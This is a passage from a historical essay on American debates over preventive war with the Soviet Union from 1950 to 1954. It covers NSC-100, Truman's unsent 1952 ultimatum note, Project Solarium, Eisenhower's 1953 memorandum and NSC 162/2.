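The government treated another outspoken officer in much the same way that weekend, over a matter unrelated to preventive war. MacArthur had sent a message to the Veterans of Foreign Wars about the importance of Formosa (now Taiwan), which contradicted Truman's policy of keeping the island neutral. Truman ordered him to withdraw it. Acheson's assistant Lucius Battle took notes of the telephone calls. Battle (1950), *Memorandum for the Record of the Events of Saturday, August 26, 1950*, records Acheson as saying that the issue was who was president of the United States, and that high officials could not make statements opposed to the government's position. Averell Harriman, Truman's adviser, agreed with the president's press secretary that something should be done about Matthews's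 statement too. An editorial in *The Charlotte News* praised Truman for correcting both Matthews and MacArthur.

Louis Johnson, still secretary of defense, wanted to let MacArthur's message stand and announce that it was one man's opinion. Acheson thought that response far too weak for MacArthur, but the administration handled Matthews's speech in almost exactly that way. Matthews had already delivered his speech, and he had far less prestige than MacArthur. Still, according to the National Guardian, the Defense Department had cleared the speech beforehand, so at least one official had read a call for aggressive war and approved it.

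Hearne compared Matthews with Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, who gave a speech in September 1946 urging a softer line towards Moscow while the secretary of state was negotiating in Paris. Truman forced Wallace out, a harsher punishment than Matthews received for proposing a war. This suggests that Truman was trying to stop his officials from making foreign policy in public rather than enforcing a rule against preventive war.

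Message discipline itself, however, made a preventive war less likely. Advocates could still talk in private, but they could not prepare the public for an attack, as Matthews and Anderson had both wanted to do. The rule lasted only as long as the president wanted it, and it did not always stop an idea from spreading. On 2 September Bernard Brodie wrote to Anderson that the affair had put Anderson's views before the nation "in a much more forceful and commanding way" than would otherwise have been possible.

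## The Korean War and the shrinking lead, 1950–1952

In late November 1950, just after American and South Korean patrols had reached the Chinese border, a huge Chinese offensive surprised the American and South Korean troops in North Korea and drove them back towards the 38th parallel, the old line between the two Koreas. Anyone who wanted to fight the communist powers before they grew stronger now had a better case than Matthews or Anderson did that summer. Chinese soldiers were killing Americans, so critics would have found it hard to call an attack on China a Pearl Harbor in reverse. The United States had about 74 atomic bombs for every Soviet one, and the ratio was falling. Truman nevertheless kept the fighting inside Korea.

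### The decision not to widen the war

By 3 December Truman's advisers had agreed to give up the aim of unifying Korea, according to the historian Samuel Wells's *Korea and the Fear of World War III*, published by the Wilson Center. They also agreed that the United States would keep fighting, avoid a general war with China and the Soviet Union, and try to negotiate a ceasefire near the 38th parallel once its position had improved. MacArthur would get no large reinforcements, because the defence of Europe came first.

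On 2 December the CIA concluded that Moscow had initiated the Chinese intervention and would accept, and might even want, a general war between the United States and China. If so, bombing China would have helped Moscow by tying down American forces in Asia. Five days later the CIA reported that Zhou Enlai, the Chinese foreign minister, had said China was ready for a third world war. Truman wrote in his diary on 9 December, "It looks like World War III is here." Wells finds that the reports made officials more afraid but also more certain of their decision. A supporter of preventive war would have drawn the opposite conclusion, that the United States no longer had a reason to wait because general war had more or less begun.

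Truman also refused to abandon Korea. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington after Truman told reporters that using the atomic bomb was under active consideration. The British wanted an immediate ceasefire and major concessions to China, but the Americans rejected both. Truman recalled in his memoirs that he told Attlee a voluntary withdrawal was out of the question, because the communists would kill the Koreans who had been loyal to the United Nations.

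Washington's main worry was still Europe. In the Chiefs' official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*, Poole (1998) explains that Korea suggested Moscow might have a master plan for world domination, because it had sanctioned an attack in a place that hardly mattered to Soviet security. Ojserkis, in *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*, argues that fear of the Soviet army in Central Europe drove American rearmament more than the fighting in Korea did. An air war against China would have used up bombers that planners needed for a war with the Soviet Union, and the Soviets could have responded in Germany, where Western armies were still weak.

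### Symington's proposal

Stuart Symington, who had left the Air Force to run the National Security Resources Board, thought this weakness was a reason to act quickly. His paper of 11 January 1951, *Recommended Policies and Actions in Light of the Grave World Situation*, told the National Security Council that the United States was in a war of survival and losing it. The Council filed the paper as NSC-100.

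Symington wanted to withdraw all United Nations troops from Korea and use the freed aircraft and ships to blockade China and attack its transport lines and the industries in Manchuria that supported the war. The United States would also arm anti-communist guerrillas in China and keep defending Formosa. If the United Nations did not agree, the United States should act with whatever allies it could find, or alone. He expected the British to object, but wrote that Washington should no longer base policies needed for its survival "on the fears of any of its allies".

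He also proposed that the United States, preferably through NATO, warn Moscow that any further Soviet aggression in listed areas of the world would lead to the atomic bombing of the Soviet Union itself. Symington thought this warning would deter attacks, justify atomic retaliation in advance, and give the United States "a measure of moral freedom" to use the bomb before a Soviet atomic attack had devastated the country.

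His reasoning was close to the case for preventive war. He wrote that the American atomic advantage was shrinking every month, and that within eighteen months the Soviets would have 800 to 1,200 bombers similar to the B-29 and enough bombs to cripple American industry. He asked "of what value are a thousand atomic bombs in caves" if the Soviets used a hundred first and destroyed the means of retaliation. He said nobody could buy time against the Soviet Union, because time favoured the Soviets. He used these facts to argue against putting off a "political showdown", but wrote that they were "not arguments in favor of" turning the present war into a general war.

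The warning was therefore not an atomic ultimatum. It set no date and did not require the Soviets to give up anything they held, so Moscow could have complied by staying where it was. The risk came from combining it with the attacks on China. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty of mutual assistance with China in February 1950, and Symington was proposing to bomb Moscow's ally while threatening Moscow with atomic war if it committed aggression. NSC-100 leaves the areas covered by the warning "to be spelled out", so it is unclear whether sending more Soviet pilots to defend Manchuria would have counted as aggression.

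Symington also undermined his own case for a showdown. He described American air defence as "almost negligible" and predicted that, even with considerable warning, it would not exceed 30 per cent efficiency by the end of 1952. The bomber force would suffer from obsolete aircraft and missing equipment. He did not expect NATO to matter in a war before 1953, and he conceded that atomic bombing alone could not defeat the Soviet Union. If the Soviets had ignored the warning, the United States would have had to back down or start a war for which, by his own account, it was unprepared. His best argument for acting anyway was that the position would be worse in 1952, but this relied on too high a forecast of Soviet strength. At the end of 1952 the Soviets probably had about half the hundred bombs in his example, and they still had no good way of delivering them to American cities.

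### Truman's reaction

The National Security Council discussed NSC-100 on 24 January 1951. Truman chaired the meeting and passed the paper to the State and Defense Departments to consider in a strategy review he had already ordered. He adopted neither its proposed withdrawal from Korea nor its proposed warning to Moscow.

His blunter comments are on a companion memorandum, Symington's *Current History of National Planning Policy*, which criticised containment, the policy of stopping communism from spreading beyond the countries it already ruled. Symington argued that containment let Moscow choose where and when to fight. In Korea, he said, the Soviets had waited until most American ground forces were committed and then brought in the Chinese. If the United States had to avoid a war with China, he asked, how could it accept a policy that might bring one on whenever it was close to winning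 a local war? He thought the Soviets held back in Berlin because everyone understood that an open attack there meant general war, and he wanted to draw similar lines around the world.

Truman filled the memorandum's margins with "Not true", "More bunk" and "drivel founded on false premises!" At the end he wrote Symington a note, addressed to "My dear Stu", calling the paper "Top Secret malarky" and a waste of Symington's time. The State Department's editors found no evidence that he ever sent it back. Most of the memorandum is about planning and mobilisation, and Truman marked the passage on Berlin with only a question mark, so the "malarky" remark is weak evidence of his view on atomic threats.

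Symington's claim that the West was losing annoyed Truman most. Where Symington wrote that the free nations were on the defensive everywhere, Truman listed Berlin, Greece, Turkey and Korea as evidence to the contrary. Beside a complaint about the lack of an organised programme, he listed the United Nations and the Rio and Atlantic treaties. Truman was disputing the main premise of preventive war, since a president who thinks his side is doing reasonably well has little reason to risk a showdown, even if his lead in bombs is shrinking.

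Truman's advisers disagreed about Soviet intentions too. Symington reported that before the Korean War the State Department and the CIA had rejected the view that the Soviets would probably use their atomic strength once they had it. Others wanted to plan for a Soviet attack by 1954 or earlier. Nobody had formally brought the dispute to Truman's attention, and Symington thought that only a decision at the top could settle it.

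### The build-up

Truman chose to rearm, though in May 1950 he had still been asking whether he could cut another half a billion dollars from an already very small military budget. Ojserkis dates the change to the first three months of the Korean War and credits Truman for it more than the military. The Chinese attack then made the programme more urgent. On 14 December Truman approved NSC-68/4, which turned that spring's plans into force targets for June 1952, two years before the original danger date.

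The table compares American forces before the Korean War with those targets and with what the build-up achieved. Symington quoted the targets in NSC-100, the warhead counts are official mid-year figures, and the other figures come from Wells.

| | Before the build-up | Target for mid-1952 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual defence budget | $13 billion (1950) | — | $60 billion (1952) |
| Men in uniform | 1.5 million | 3.2 million | 3.3 million |
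| Army divisions | 10 | equivalent of 24 | 18 |
| Major warships | 237 | — | 342 |
| Air Force wings | 48 | 95 | 72 |
| Atomic warheads | 299 (mid-1950) | — | 841 (mid-1952) |

The budget had already reached $48 billion in 1951, and it fell to $47 billion in 1953. These totals exclude military aid to other countries. Ojserkis describes a near tripling in two years, while Wells's figures show more than a fourfold rise, probably because Ojserkis counts money spent and Wells counts money Congress voted. The difference matters because a bomber funded in 1951 might not reach a squadron until 1953.

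The Air Force increased its number of wings by half but was still about a quarter short of its target. Even so, it now had slightly more than the 70 groups Symington had wanted when he was its secretary, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The United States also sent four more divisions to Europe and began building the largest nuclear weapons plants in the world.

The effort was modest by the standards of the Second World War. Symington pointed out that the United States planned to spend 6.9 per cent of its output on defence in fiscal year 1951, compared with 18.8 per cent in 1942. But the country could evidently improve its military position a great deal without fighting.

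### Truman's private ultimatum

Armistice talks began in Korea in July 1951 and continued into the winter. On 27 January 1952 Truman wrote a private note, which the Truman Library (1952) has published in full. He compared negotiating with communist governments to dealing with the head of a drug ring, and suspected that the Chinese had asked for a ceasefire only to resupply their front lines. He wrote that the "proper approach now" would be a ten-day ultimatum to Moscow.

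Truman wrote that the United States would announce its intention to blockade the Chinese coast from Korea to Indochina and destroy every military base in Manchuria. If there was further interference, it would "eliminate" whatever ports or cities it needed to. Moscow could avoid this by getting all Chinese troops out of Korea and ending its supplies of war material to China. Truman also demanded freedom for Poland, Hungary, Romania and the Baltic states. He then wrote, "This means all out war," and said that Moscow, Leningrad, Peking, Shanghai and six other cities would be eliminated, along with every factory in China and the Soviet Union.

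The note never mentions atomic bombs, but in 1952 the United States had no other way to carry out such a threat, so it was an atomic ultimatum. Its demands went much further than Symington's. NSC-100 called for the Soviets to stop expanding, while Truman's note called for them to give up much of Eastern Europe within ten days, which Stalin would almost certainly have refused to do. The blockade and attacks on Manchuria in the note were very similar to those Symington had proposed.

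Truman did not send the note. The public learned of it only in August 1980, when the New York Times printed an abridged version, according to *Truman and nuclear war* (Marcy, 1980), an article in a communist weekly. Truman was probably venting his anger, since the list of demands grows as he writes and he says nothing about allies, the Soviet army or the number of bombs available. In public he took pride in the opposite policy, saying at a news conference on 8 May 1952 that "we have been successful in preventing a third world war" (Truman Library, 1952). Still, the note shows that Truman, who had called preventive war a weapon of dictators, could imagine threatening something very like it when he was angry enough.

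### Trachtenberg's thesis

In *A "Wasting Asset"*, a 1988–89 article cited in *Strategy for an Atomic Stalemate*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that American officials saw their nuclear lead as temporary after the Soviet test of 1949. In 1950 and 1951 they felt too weak for a showdown, so they avoided one until the country had rearmed. As the new forces arrived in 1952 and 1953, officials became more willing to risk a wider war. They also expected this period of strength to end once the Soviets had a large enough arsenal of their own.

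The thesis explains why the United States was so cautious in 1950, when its lead in bombs was 74 to 1. Officials judged their position by whether the country could fight and survive a general war, which depended on bombers, overseas bases, air defences and armies in Europe as well as the number of bombs. By that standard the United States was weaker in 1950 than in 1952, although its lead in bombs had fallen to about 20 to 1 by then.

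Trachtenberg's main evidence is the change in what officials would consider doing in Korea. In December 1950 they ruled out a general war with China. *Davy Crockett and the Boy Scouts* (2024), a study of how the United States managed the war, reports that two years later General Mark Clark, the American commander in the Far East, had only one proposal for the incoming president, a massive escalation in both the force used and the area attacked. NSC-100 also supports Trachtenberg's argument. In it Symington, who opposed delay, complained that the State Department planned to tell Moscow its conditions for peace only when the country had "achieved the shield of its greatest strength". If he described the department's position fairly, its officials intended to have a confrontation, at least a diplomatic one, but were postponing it.

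But Symington's own view fits Trachtenberg's thesis poorly. He thought the United States was weak in January 1951, and he wanted to act sooner for that reason. Weakness made people cautious only if they believed that rearmament would work. Truman's ultimatum is also weak evidence for the thesis. The date fits, but Truman was complaining about the Chinese and never mentioned the growth of American forces.

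Frustration could also explain Clark's proposal. The fighting had been deadlocked for more than a year, and *Davy Crockett and the Boy Scouts* presents his plan as a sign that he had little else to offer. He might have asked to escalate whatever the strategic balance was.

American policy changed less than the talk of preventive war did. The West Point historian Gibby finds in *National Policy and Military Strategy* that Truman's wish to limit the war gave nearly every military decision between July 1951 and December 1952 a diplomatic or political side. Poole calls his chapter on 1952 "Rearmament Retarded", which suggests the government was not hurrying to become strong enough for a showdown. Even Eisenhower's review of strategy ended closer to containment than some of the Truman administration's main policy statements had been, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Reassessing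 U.S. Strategy in the Aftermath of the Korean War* (2009).

Trachtenberg could answer that orders placed in 1951 were still arriving in 1952 and 1953, so American strength grew even while budgets fell. He could also say that being readier to run risks is different from wanting a war. Both answers are reasonable, but they make the thesis harder to test. If officials held back in 1951 because they were weak, and later because the Soviets had more bombs, there may never have been a year when the United States was strong enough to attack and still safe from serious retaliation. Restraint would then fit both Trachtenberg's account and the view that American leaders never wanted such a war. According to an article in the Small Wars Journal, for example, the decision not to use atomic weapons in Korea set the precedent for a lasting tradition of nuclear restraint. But that tradition cannot explain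 the decision that began it. Weakness and the priority of Europe explain the December 1950 decision well enough, though I would not rely on either of them alone for 1952.

### How rearmament reopened the question

NSC-68 had recommended rearmament as a way to avoid both preventive war and decline, and Wells describes the strike force that rearmament paid for as a means of deterring the Soviets and guarding against surprise attack. But the same forces made an American first strike more practical. More bombers and bombs could hit more Soviet airfields on the first day. More divisions in Germany could slow a Soviet advance, which weakened the hostage argument. Even air defences would have helped an attacker, by reducing the damage from retaliation. Suppose the Soviets had 40 bombs and an American first strike destroyed half of them. Without air defences, the other 20 might reach their targets.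 Defences that stopped 30 per cent would reduce that to 14, which would still have been a catastrophe.

In 1950 a president could reject preventive war simply because the United States was not ready for a general war. That reason weakened with each year of rearmament, so a president increasingly needed other reasons. Moscow could not easily tell what the new forces were for, and Ojserkis finds that the Soviet Union began its own arms build-up in 1950–1951.

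Rearmament also made preventive war less necessary, but only while the country could afford the spending. Symington, who wanted faster rearmament than almost anyone, warned Truman that years of very high military spending carried a growing danger of "economic disaster".

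## Eisenhower's policy review of 1953

Eisenhower shared Symington's worry about the cost of a long arms race. The Truman administration had left him a paper, NSC-141, that called for about $20 billion more for national security. On 8 May 1953 he discussed strategy with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, in the White House sun room, or solarium. They decided to have experts work out several rival strategies before the government chose one. *Solarium at 70* (Hudson, 2023) describes the exercise, which was named after the room.

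### Three teams and three strategies

In *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State*, Eisenhower (1953) asked Dulles to lend officials to Project Solarium for about six weeks from around 10 June. Three task forces would meet at the National War College in Washington, and the organisers suggested a cover story that the visitors were reviewing the teaching of national security. The people recommended for Task Force A included George Kennan, as chairman, and Paul Nitze, whose draft of NSC-68 Kennan had criticised.

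The organisers assigned each task force a strategy to argue for. The table draws on the summaries in *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)* (1953).

| Task force and chairman | Strategy it had to defend | Whom time favoured | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, George Kennan | Containment: keep the West strong and exploit Soviet weaknesses without materially raising the risk of general war | The West, if it kept up its strength | About $40 billion a year in the long run, perhaps somewhat more |
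| B, Major General James McCormack | A line around the Soviet bloc, with general war if the bloc's forces crossed it | The West, if it could turn changes in the Soviet bloc to its advantage | No long-term cut from existing levels, but steadier spending and no small wars to pay for |
| C, Vice Admiral Richard Conolly | Rollback: disrupt the Soviet bloc and shrink it, accepting more risk but not starting a general war | The Soviets, unless the United States reversed the trend | $60 billion a year in 1954 and 1955, falling below $45 billion by 1958 |

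Task Force B told Eisenhower that atomic weapons left the United States two main choices, a preventive war "while the U.S. has a wide lead" or whatever policy would keep the peace longest. Its next sentence was "Preventive war is rejected." Lay's summary gives no reason, so McCormack's team may have thought the point needed no argument. The team instead wanted Congress to pass a resolution warning Moscow that any military advance beyond the Soviet bloc's existing borders would mean general war. Symington had proposed a very similar warning in 1951.

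Conolly's Task Force C accepted more of the case for preventive war than the others. It told the Council that the Soviet Union would not fall apart by itself but "must and can be shaken apart". It believed time had been working against the United States, and it planned its first phase around an estimate that the Soviets could deal the country a destructive blow in five years. That put the danger in 1958, four years later than the date in NSC-68. By then the task force wanted Soviet troops out of East Germany and Austria, and Germany united, rearmed and friendly to the West. If the fighting in Korea continued, it proposed using atomic weapons there and extending the air and sea war to China. Because the allies would probably object, it proposed revealing the whole plan to them only gradually.

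Kennan's team replied that the Soviet system might change, and had already shown signs of changing since Stalin's death in March. The team also asked what the United States would replace the Soviet government with if it won a war, since the team saw no group in Russia that could form a democratic one. Task Force C had no good answer to this question. NSC-68 had also doubted that an American victory would produce a better Russia.

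### The deadline proposal

General James Doolittle headed the panel that wrote the task forces' charters. Hudson corrects a 1956 report in Fortune that he had led one of the task forces. Doolittle's panel is also associated with the harsher idea of giving the Soviet Union a fixed period to agree to American terms and going to war if it refused. Truman had privately written out a similar atomic ultimatum in 1952.

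None of the three strategies in Lay's summaries sets a deadline for the Soviets to meet American demands or face general war. If Doolittle's panel did propose one, somebody dropped it before the task forces received their assignments, and Eisenhower never got a worked-out case for it from Solarium. Such a deadline would have combined Task Force C's demands with Task Force B's threat. Task Force C, under Conolly, had a timetable for Soviet withdrawals but no permission to start a general war if the Soviets missed it, while Task Force B, under McCormack, threatened general war without asking the Soviets to give anything up. Because the demands and the threat were kept separate, no date could by itself commit the United States to war.

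### What Eisenhower took from Solarium

The task forces presented their conclusions to Eisenhower and the National Security Council on 16 July. Eisenhower pencilled a note as he listened: "Global war as a defense of freedom. Almost contradiction in terms." Andrew Goodpaster, an army officer whom the organisers had recommended for Task Force C, claimed years later that Eisenhower had opposed rollback from the start, but Eisenhower still gave it a full hearing.

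The Fortune article concluded that Eisenhower had combined the strategies of Task Forces A and B. This fairly describes the policy he approved in October, which kept Kennan's long view and relied, as McCormack had, on the threat of atomic retaliation. Hudson warns that Solarium's reputation grew long afterward. The government kept the documents secret until the mid-1980s, when historians were already revising their low opinion of Eisenhower, and his administration rarely mentioned the exercise after 1953. It is easy to overstate how much the six-week exercise shaped the policy, which also owed a good deal to budget concerns.

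### The memorandum of 8 September

A month after the Soviet fusion test of 12 August, Eisenhower was still gathering advice about it. Lewis Strauss, who had become chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that summer, answered the president's questions on 17 September in *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities* (Strauss, 1953).

In early September Dulles proposed "a spectacular effort to relax world tensions", including a plan for demilitarisation. Eisenhower, who was also planning a series of frank speeches about atomic weapons, replied in a memorandum on 8 September. He wanted the government to explain patiently that the men in the Kremlin knew how destructive the new weapons were, and that if they still refused any honest effort at international control, Americans had to assume they were thinking of using the weapons aggressively.

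The United States would then have to be ready at every moment to do the Soviet Union more damage than the Soviets could hope to do in return. Eisenhower thought this would deter an attack, but that if the contest went on indefinitely, the cost would "either drive us to war" or lead to "some form of dictatorial government". He concluded that Americans would in that case have to consider whether their "duty to future generations" required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment".

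Eisenhower's reasoning differed from the usual argument for preventive war. Anderson and Symington worried that the United States was losing its lead. Eisenhower assumed it could keep its lead, but worried about what permanent rearmament, which NSC-68 proposed instead of war, would do to the country.

One weakness in this reasoning is that a government might refuse international inspection simply because it was behind and did not want an agreement to keep it there. Eisenhower's National Security Council also wrote in October 1953 that both sides would find such inspection extremely hard to accept while they distrusted each other.

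The claim about cost was also disputed. Task Force A had told Eisenhower in July that there was "no question" the economy could support a high level of readiness for ten years or more. The other two task forces broadly agreed. They thought the real limit was how much the country could produce, rather than the danger of bankruptcy. The later record supports them, since the United States maintained a very expensive deterrent for almost four more decades and remained a democracy.

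Starting a war would probably not have saved American freedom either. Existing plans for full mobilisation assigned as much as 66 per cent of national output to the war effort, a figure Task Force A considered unrealistic. A president who attacked to avoid economic controls would immediately have had to impose much stricter ones, possibly while bombs fell on American cities. Eisenhower's pencilled note from July suggests he had already seen this difficulty.

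Anyone acting on Eisenhower's argument would also have had to attack before knowing whether the arms race was unaffordable, which was the argument's main premise. Americans could have found out only after paying for the race for many years, by which time the Soviet Union would have had far more hydrogen bombs and the best moment for an attack would have passed.

### How seriously he meant it

Eisenhower may well have meant the memorandum as a serious proposal. Truman's private ultimatum of 1952 was an outburst, but Eisenhower was writing to his secretary of state about policy, and he described starting a war as a possible duty. A month later he told the Council he did not think anyone present considered the cost of winning a global war against the Soviet Union too high.

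Eisenhower's behaviour in the following weeks suggests the opposite, however. Within days he proposed that the nuclear powers hand over some of their atomic material for peaceful use, an idea that became his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December. In his summary of the memorandum for Robert Bowie, who now ran the Policy Planning Staff, Dulles said that if the Soviets rejected a fair offer, the United States would have to draw its own conclusions and make its own plans. Robert Cutler, the president's national security adviser, thought the offer's main value was that a Soviet refusal would give the United States a chance to adopt a better long-term policy. He cited the risk of war as a reason to change the existing policy, warning that if it went on for many years it could damage the economy and free institutions and provoke the West "through frustration into armed conflict".

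Eisenhower also liked to push other people's arguments to their limit. According to the National Security Council's minutes of 7 October 1953, some officials wanted to meet the costs of security first and worry about the economy second. He replied that this position would ultimately lead to general mobilisation and "out-and-out regimentation". Americans would make sacrifices for two or three years, he said, but no eloquence would persuade them to do so indefinitely. He also said that the United States could "lick the whole world" if it was willing to adopt Hitler's system. He had reasoned the same way in the September memorandum, but this time he did not go on to raise the question of preventive war, and he used the argument to support a cheaper defence.

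At the same meeting George Humphrey, the secretary of the treasury, said that the United States ought to spend more if it expected a Soviet attack within a year, or thought it might have to attack the Soviet Union itself. If it expected the threat to last for decades, it had to spend less. Eisenhower said he was inclined to agree with Humphrey about the long run, and a president planning to start a war soon would hardly have chosen to economise then. Harold Stassen, who ran foreign aid, still allowed for a showdown. He told the Council that the current programme would also suit the United States if it later had to "force an issue with the Soviet Union".

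Historians generally agree that Eisenhower rejected preventive war, and the memorandum fits that view if he wrote it mainly to show why deterrence had to become cheaper. He believed in the danger he described and changed American policy to avoid it, so the memorandum was more than a thought experiment. But he did not answer his own question. If deterrence had proved unaffordable, he would have had a reason, by his own argument, to consider war again.

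### NSC 162/2

Eisenhower approved the new policy, set out in the National Security Council's NSC 162/2 (1953), on 30 October. NSC 162/2 defines the problem as meeting the Soviet threat without "seriously weakening the U.S. economy" or undermining American values and institutions. It calls for a strong military with emphasis on the ability to inflict "massive retaliatory damage". The United States would rely more on bombers and atomic weapons, which cost less than large armies, and it hoped eventually to bring some troops home. Contemporaries called this the New Look.

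The Joint Chiefs disliked the word "emphasis". The National Security Council's minutes of 29 October 1953 record an argument between Eisenhower and Admiral Robert Carney, the head of the Navy, who feared that bombers would get first claim on the money. Eisenhower replied that "deterring war was even more important than winning a war", and that nothing deterred war as well as the power to retaliate. He kept the wording and refused to let the record show that the Chiefs had dissented. His position was consistent with his September memorandum, which had called for such a retaliatory force, but he now hoped to be able to afford it.

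The Council thought that Soviet bombers on one-way missions could already do serious damage to the United States and might soon be able to cripple it. It nevertheless considered a deliberate Soviet attack unlikely, at least until the middle of 1955. Once both sides had plenty of bombs and the means to deliver them, neither could prevent retaliation, and the result could be a stalemate in which both were reluctant to start a general war. The Council worried that the Soviets might still attack if they believed they could destroy the American bombers by surprise. It also saw that Task Force B's threat would weaken with time, because Moscow would find it harder to believe that Washington would start a mutually devastating war over a local attack.

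The Council wanted to use the time before that stalemate to put the West in a strong position and negotiate before both sides had "nuclear plenty". Someone who feared a declining lead could instead have treated the stalemate as a deadline for war. The Council was not optimistic about the talks, but it hoped that Soviet leaders might eventually become more willing to settle as revolutionary zeal faded and their people demanded more consumer goods. It also decided that the United States would not try to dictate how the Soviet Union organised its politics and economy, a much more modest aim than Task Force C's.

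The policy set no date by which American forces had to be ready for war. Earlier policies had set such dates, so Joseph Dodge, the budget director, asked at the meeting of 29 October for an assurance that this one did not, and he received it. A country that builds its forces to a peak for one year must then keep paying for that peak or let its readiness decline, which gives it another reason to fight while it is ready. Planning for a threat with no end date removed that pressure and let Eisenhower spread the cost over time.

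The Council also removed a less obvious trigger at that meeting. The draft required a radical re-examination of policy towards the Soviet Union whenever there was "substantial evidence" that the Soviets were likely to become able to knock out the American atomic force. Preventive war would have been an obvious option in such a review. Strauss doubted that the United States would ever be sure of such evidence, or have time to rethink its policy if it was. At Eisenhower's suggestion, the Council replaced the sentence with a requirement for continuous study and regular reports.

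Eisenhower was less willing to rule out the use of force in advance. During the drafting, the State Department wanted a flat prohibition on aggressive military action against Soviet bloc territory. The Pentagon objected, and Eisenhower said he would personally prefer to remove the paragraph. By 29 October it was gone, and Dulles told the Council that some of his staff were concerned about operations such as detaching Albania from the Soviet bloc or attacking Hainan, the Chinese island that Task Force C had wanted Nationalist troops to capture. Dulles accepted the omission on the understanding that the Council would consider any such operation before it was undertaken. Neither example involved an attack on the Soviet Union itself, so Eisenhower's objection is poor evidence that he wanted to keep preventive war available. But the omission left basic security policy without an explicit ban on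 preventive war. The Council added one only after the Joint Chiefs had raised the question again.

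## The Joint Chiefs' challenge and the formal ban, 1954–1955

NSC-68 had picked 1954 as the year of maximum danger. That spring, the Advance Study Group, a team of officers who did planning for the Joint Chiefs, suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war with the Soviet Union before Soviet thermonuclear strength matured. This was a proposal for preventive war in the strict sense, since the group was not responding to an imminent attack and offered Moscow no way to avoid the war.

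General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, objected that such a war would violate the country's founding principles and that most Americans would find it abhorrent. NSC-68 had made much the same argument, but Ridgway was one of the men who would have had to fight the war. He also had professional reasons to dislike the idea, though it is hard to know how much they influenced him. The New Look was shrinking the Army to pay for bombers, and his outnumbered divisions in Germany would have faced the Soviet response to an American attack.

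At the Air War College, which Orvil Anderson had commanded until 1950, Colonel Raymond Sleeper led a study in 1953 and 1954 called Project Control, which explored how the United States might use command of the air to make the Soviet Union change its behaviour. It would start with reconnaissance flights over Soviet territory and increase the pressure if Moscow resisted. The model was the Royal Air Force's policing of Iraq between the wars, when it threatened villages from the air and bombed those that defied it, with no risk that the villagers could bomb Britain in return. Moscow could in theory give in at any stage, so Project Control was not a plan for immediate war. But if Moscow refused, the United States would have had to back down or start bombing, which made the scheme close to an atomic ultimatum.

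### Pressing Moscow while the lead lasted

The Chiefs themselves asked for something milder in a memorandum on negotiating with the Soviet bloc, which they sent to Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, on 23 June 1954 (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1954). They expected the Soviets to neutralise American atomic superiority late in the period from fiscal year 1956 to 1959, or roughly between mid-1957 and mid-1959. They argued that Western governments therefore had to draw up their "just demands" and press for them "while the United States still holds atomic superiority".

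The memorandum does not set out those demands, but it lists eight actions by which Moscow could prove its good faith. They include freeing a million or more German and Japanese prisoners, letting the satellite countries choose their own governments, withdrawing Soviet forces to the Soviet border and removing the Iron Curtain. The Chiefs would have accepted some of these as enough proof. Until Moscow took such steps, they wanted the United States to stop negotiating with it about disarmament, atomic energy or anything else, and to announce this publicly and repeatedly.

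The Joint Chiefs set no deadline for the demands and no penalty for refusing them. They threatened force only against further communist expansion, and they wanted to respond to it with action that put the Soviet regime itself at risk. They were therefore proposing to accept more risk of war. The memorandum records no dissent from Ridgway, who had objected strongly to the Advance Study Group's paper.

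The lack of a penalty was also the proposal's main weakness. Moscow was very unlikely to give up Eastern Europe just because Washington asked firmly. If Moscow refused, the Chiefs could have repeated the demand with no more effect, or added a threat, which would have made the demand an ultimatum.

The historical evidence the Joint Chiefs cited also gave their case little support. They pointed out that the Soviets had brought some 800 million people under communist control while the United States held first a monopoly and then a large superiority in atomic weapons, and concluded that the Soviets would behave even worse once that superiority was gone. But the same evidence could equally mean that the lead had never given Washington much influence over Soviet behavior, in which case Washington had less to lose by letting it shrink.

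### What to do with a victory

That same June, Eisenhower privately asked a group of senior officers what they would do with the victory if they could destroy Moscow, Leningrad and the other main Soviet centres within a day. Such a victory would leave them a ruined area from the Elbe to Vladivostok, with no government, no communications and a starving population.

This was a good reply to officers who argued from American superiority, because greater superiority made the problem worse. The explosive yield of the American stockpile had grown about eightyfold since 1949. Kennan's team had asked in 1953 who would govern Russia after an American victory, and Eisenhower now doubted that there would be much left to govern.

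A supporter of preventive war could have answered that a later war would ruin Russia just as thoroughly, and the United States as well. Eisenhower's question did not refute that, but the ruin he pointed to meant that anyone proposing an early war needed to be very sure that a later one was coming.

At a news conference on 11 August, Ray Scherer of NBC told Eisenhower that people "in high places" were suggesting a preventive war with the communist world. Eisenhower replied that the term could only mean a quick police action to avoid "a terrific cataclysm of destruction later" (*The President's News Conference*, Eisenhower, 1954). He said that such a war, fought with atomic and hydrogen bombs, would itself leave several cities in ruins and many thousands of people dead or mangled. He called preventive war "an impossibility today" and said he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed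 it.

Eisenhower won this argument partly through how he defined preventive war. If it has to be quick and bring few losses, no nuclear war can qualify. Someone like Anderson promised only that it would be less terrible than the war that would otherwise follow. Eisenhower also did not say whose cities would lie in ruins. In 1954 they would mostly have been Soviet and perhaps European, since few Soviet bombers could have reached the United States.

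Chalmers Roberts of the *Washington Post* asked whether the president had any reasons besides military ones for rejecting preventive war. Eisenhower recalled a monk in a Conan Doyle novel who had seven reasons for leaving the church, the first being that he had been thrown out, so nobody needed to hear the other six. He said there were "all sorts of reasons, moral and political and everything else", but that preventive war was too unthinkable for him to go through them.

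Truman had told the country in 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. Eisenhower's answer committed him to less. He objected to the destructiveness of the weapons, and that objection would weaken if someone found a way to win without such destruction. But his answer was probably more persuasive to officers, since he was a general who had planned very large operations and he did not accuse them of thinking like the enemy. It also went much further in rejecting preventive war than his private memorandum to Dulles eleven months earlier, where he had allowed that starting a war might become a duty.

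### "Where and how"

The Chiefs brought their case to the National Security Council that autumn, during a review of basic policy. In October, Lay had circulated a summary of existing policy that repeated the aim of negotiating from strength before both sides had atomic plenty. The Chiefs treated that aim as a deadline for getting results.

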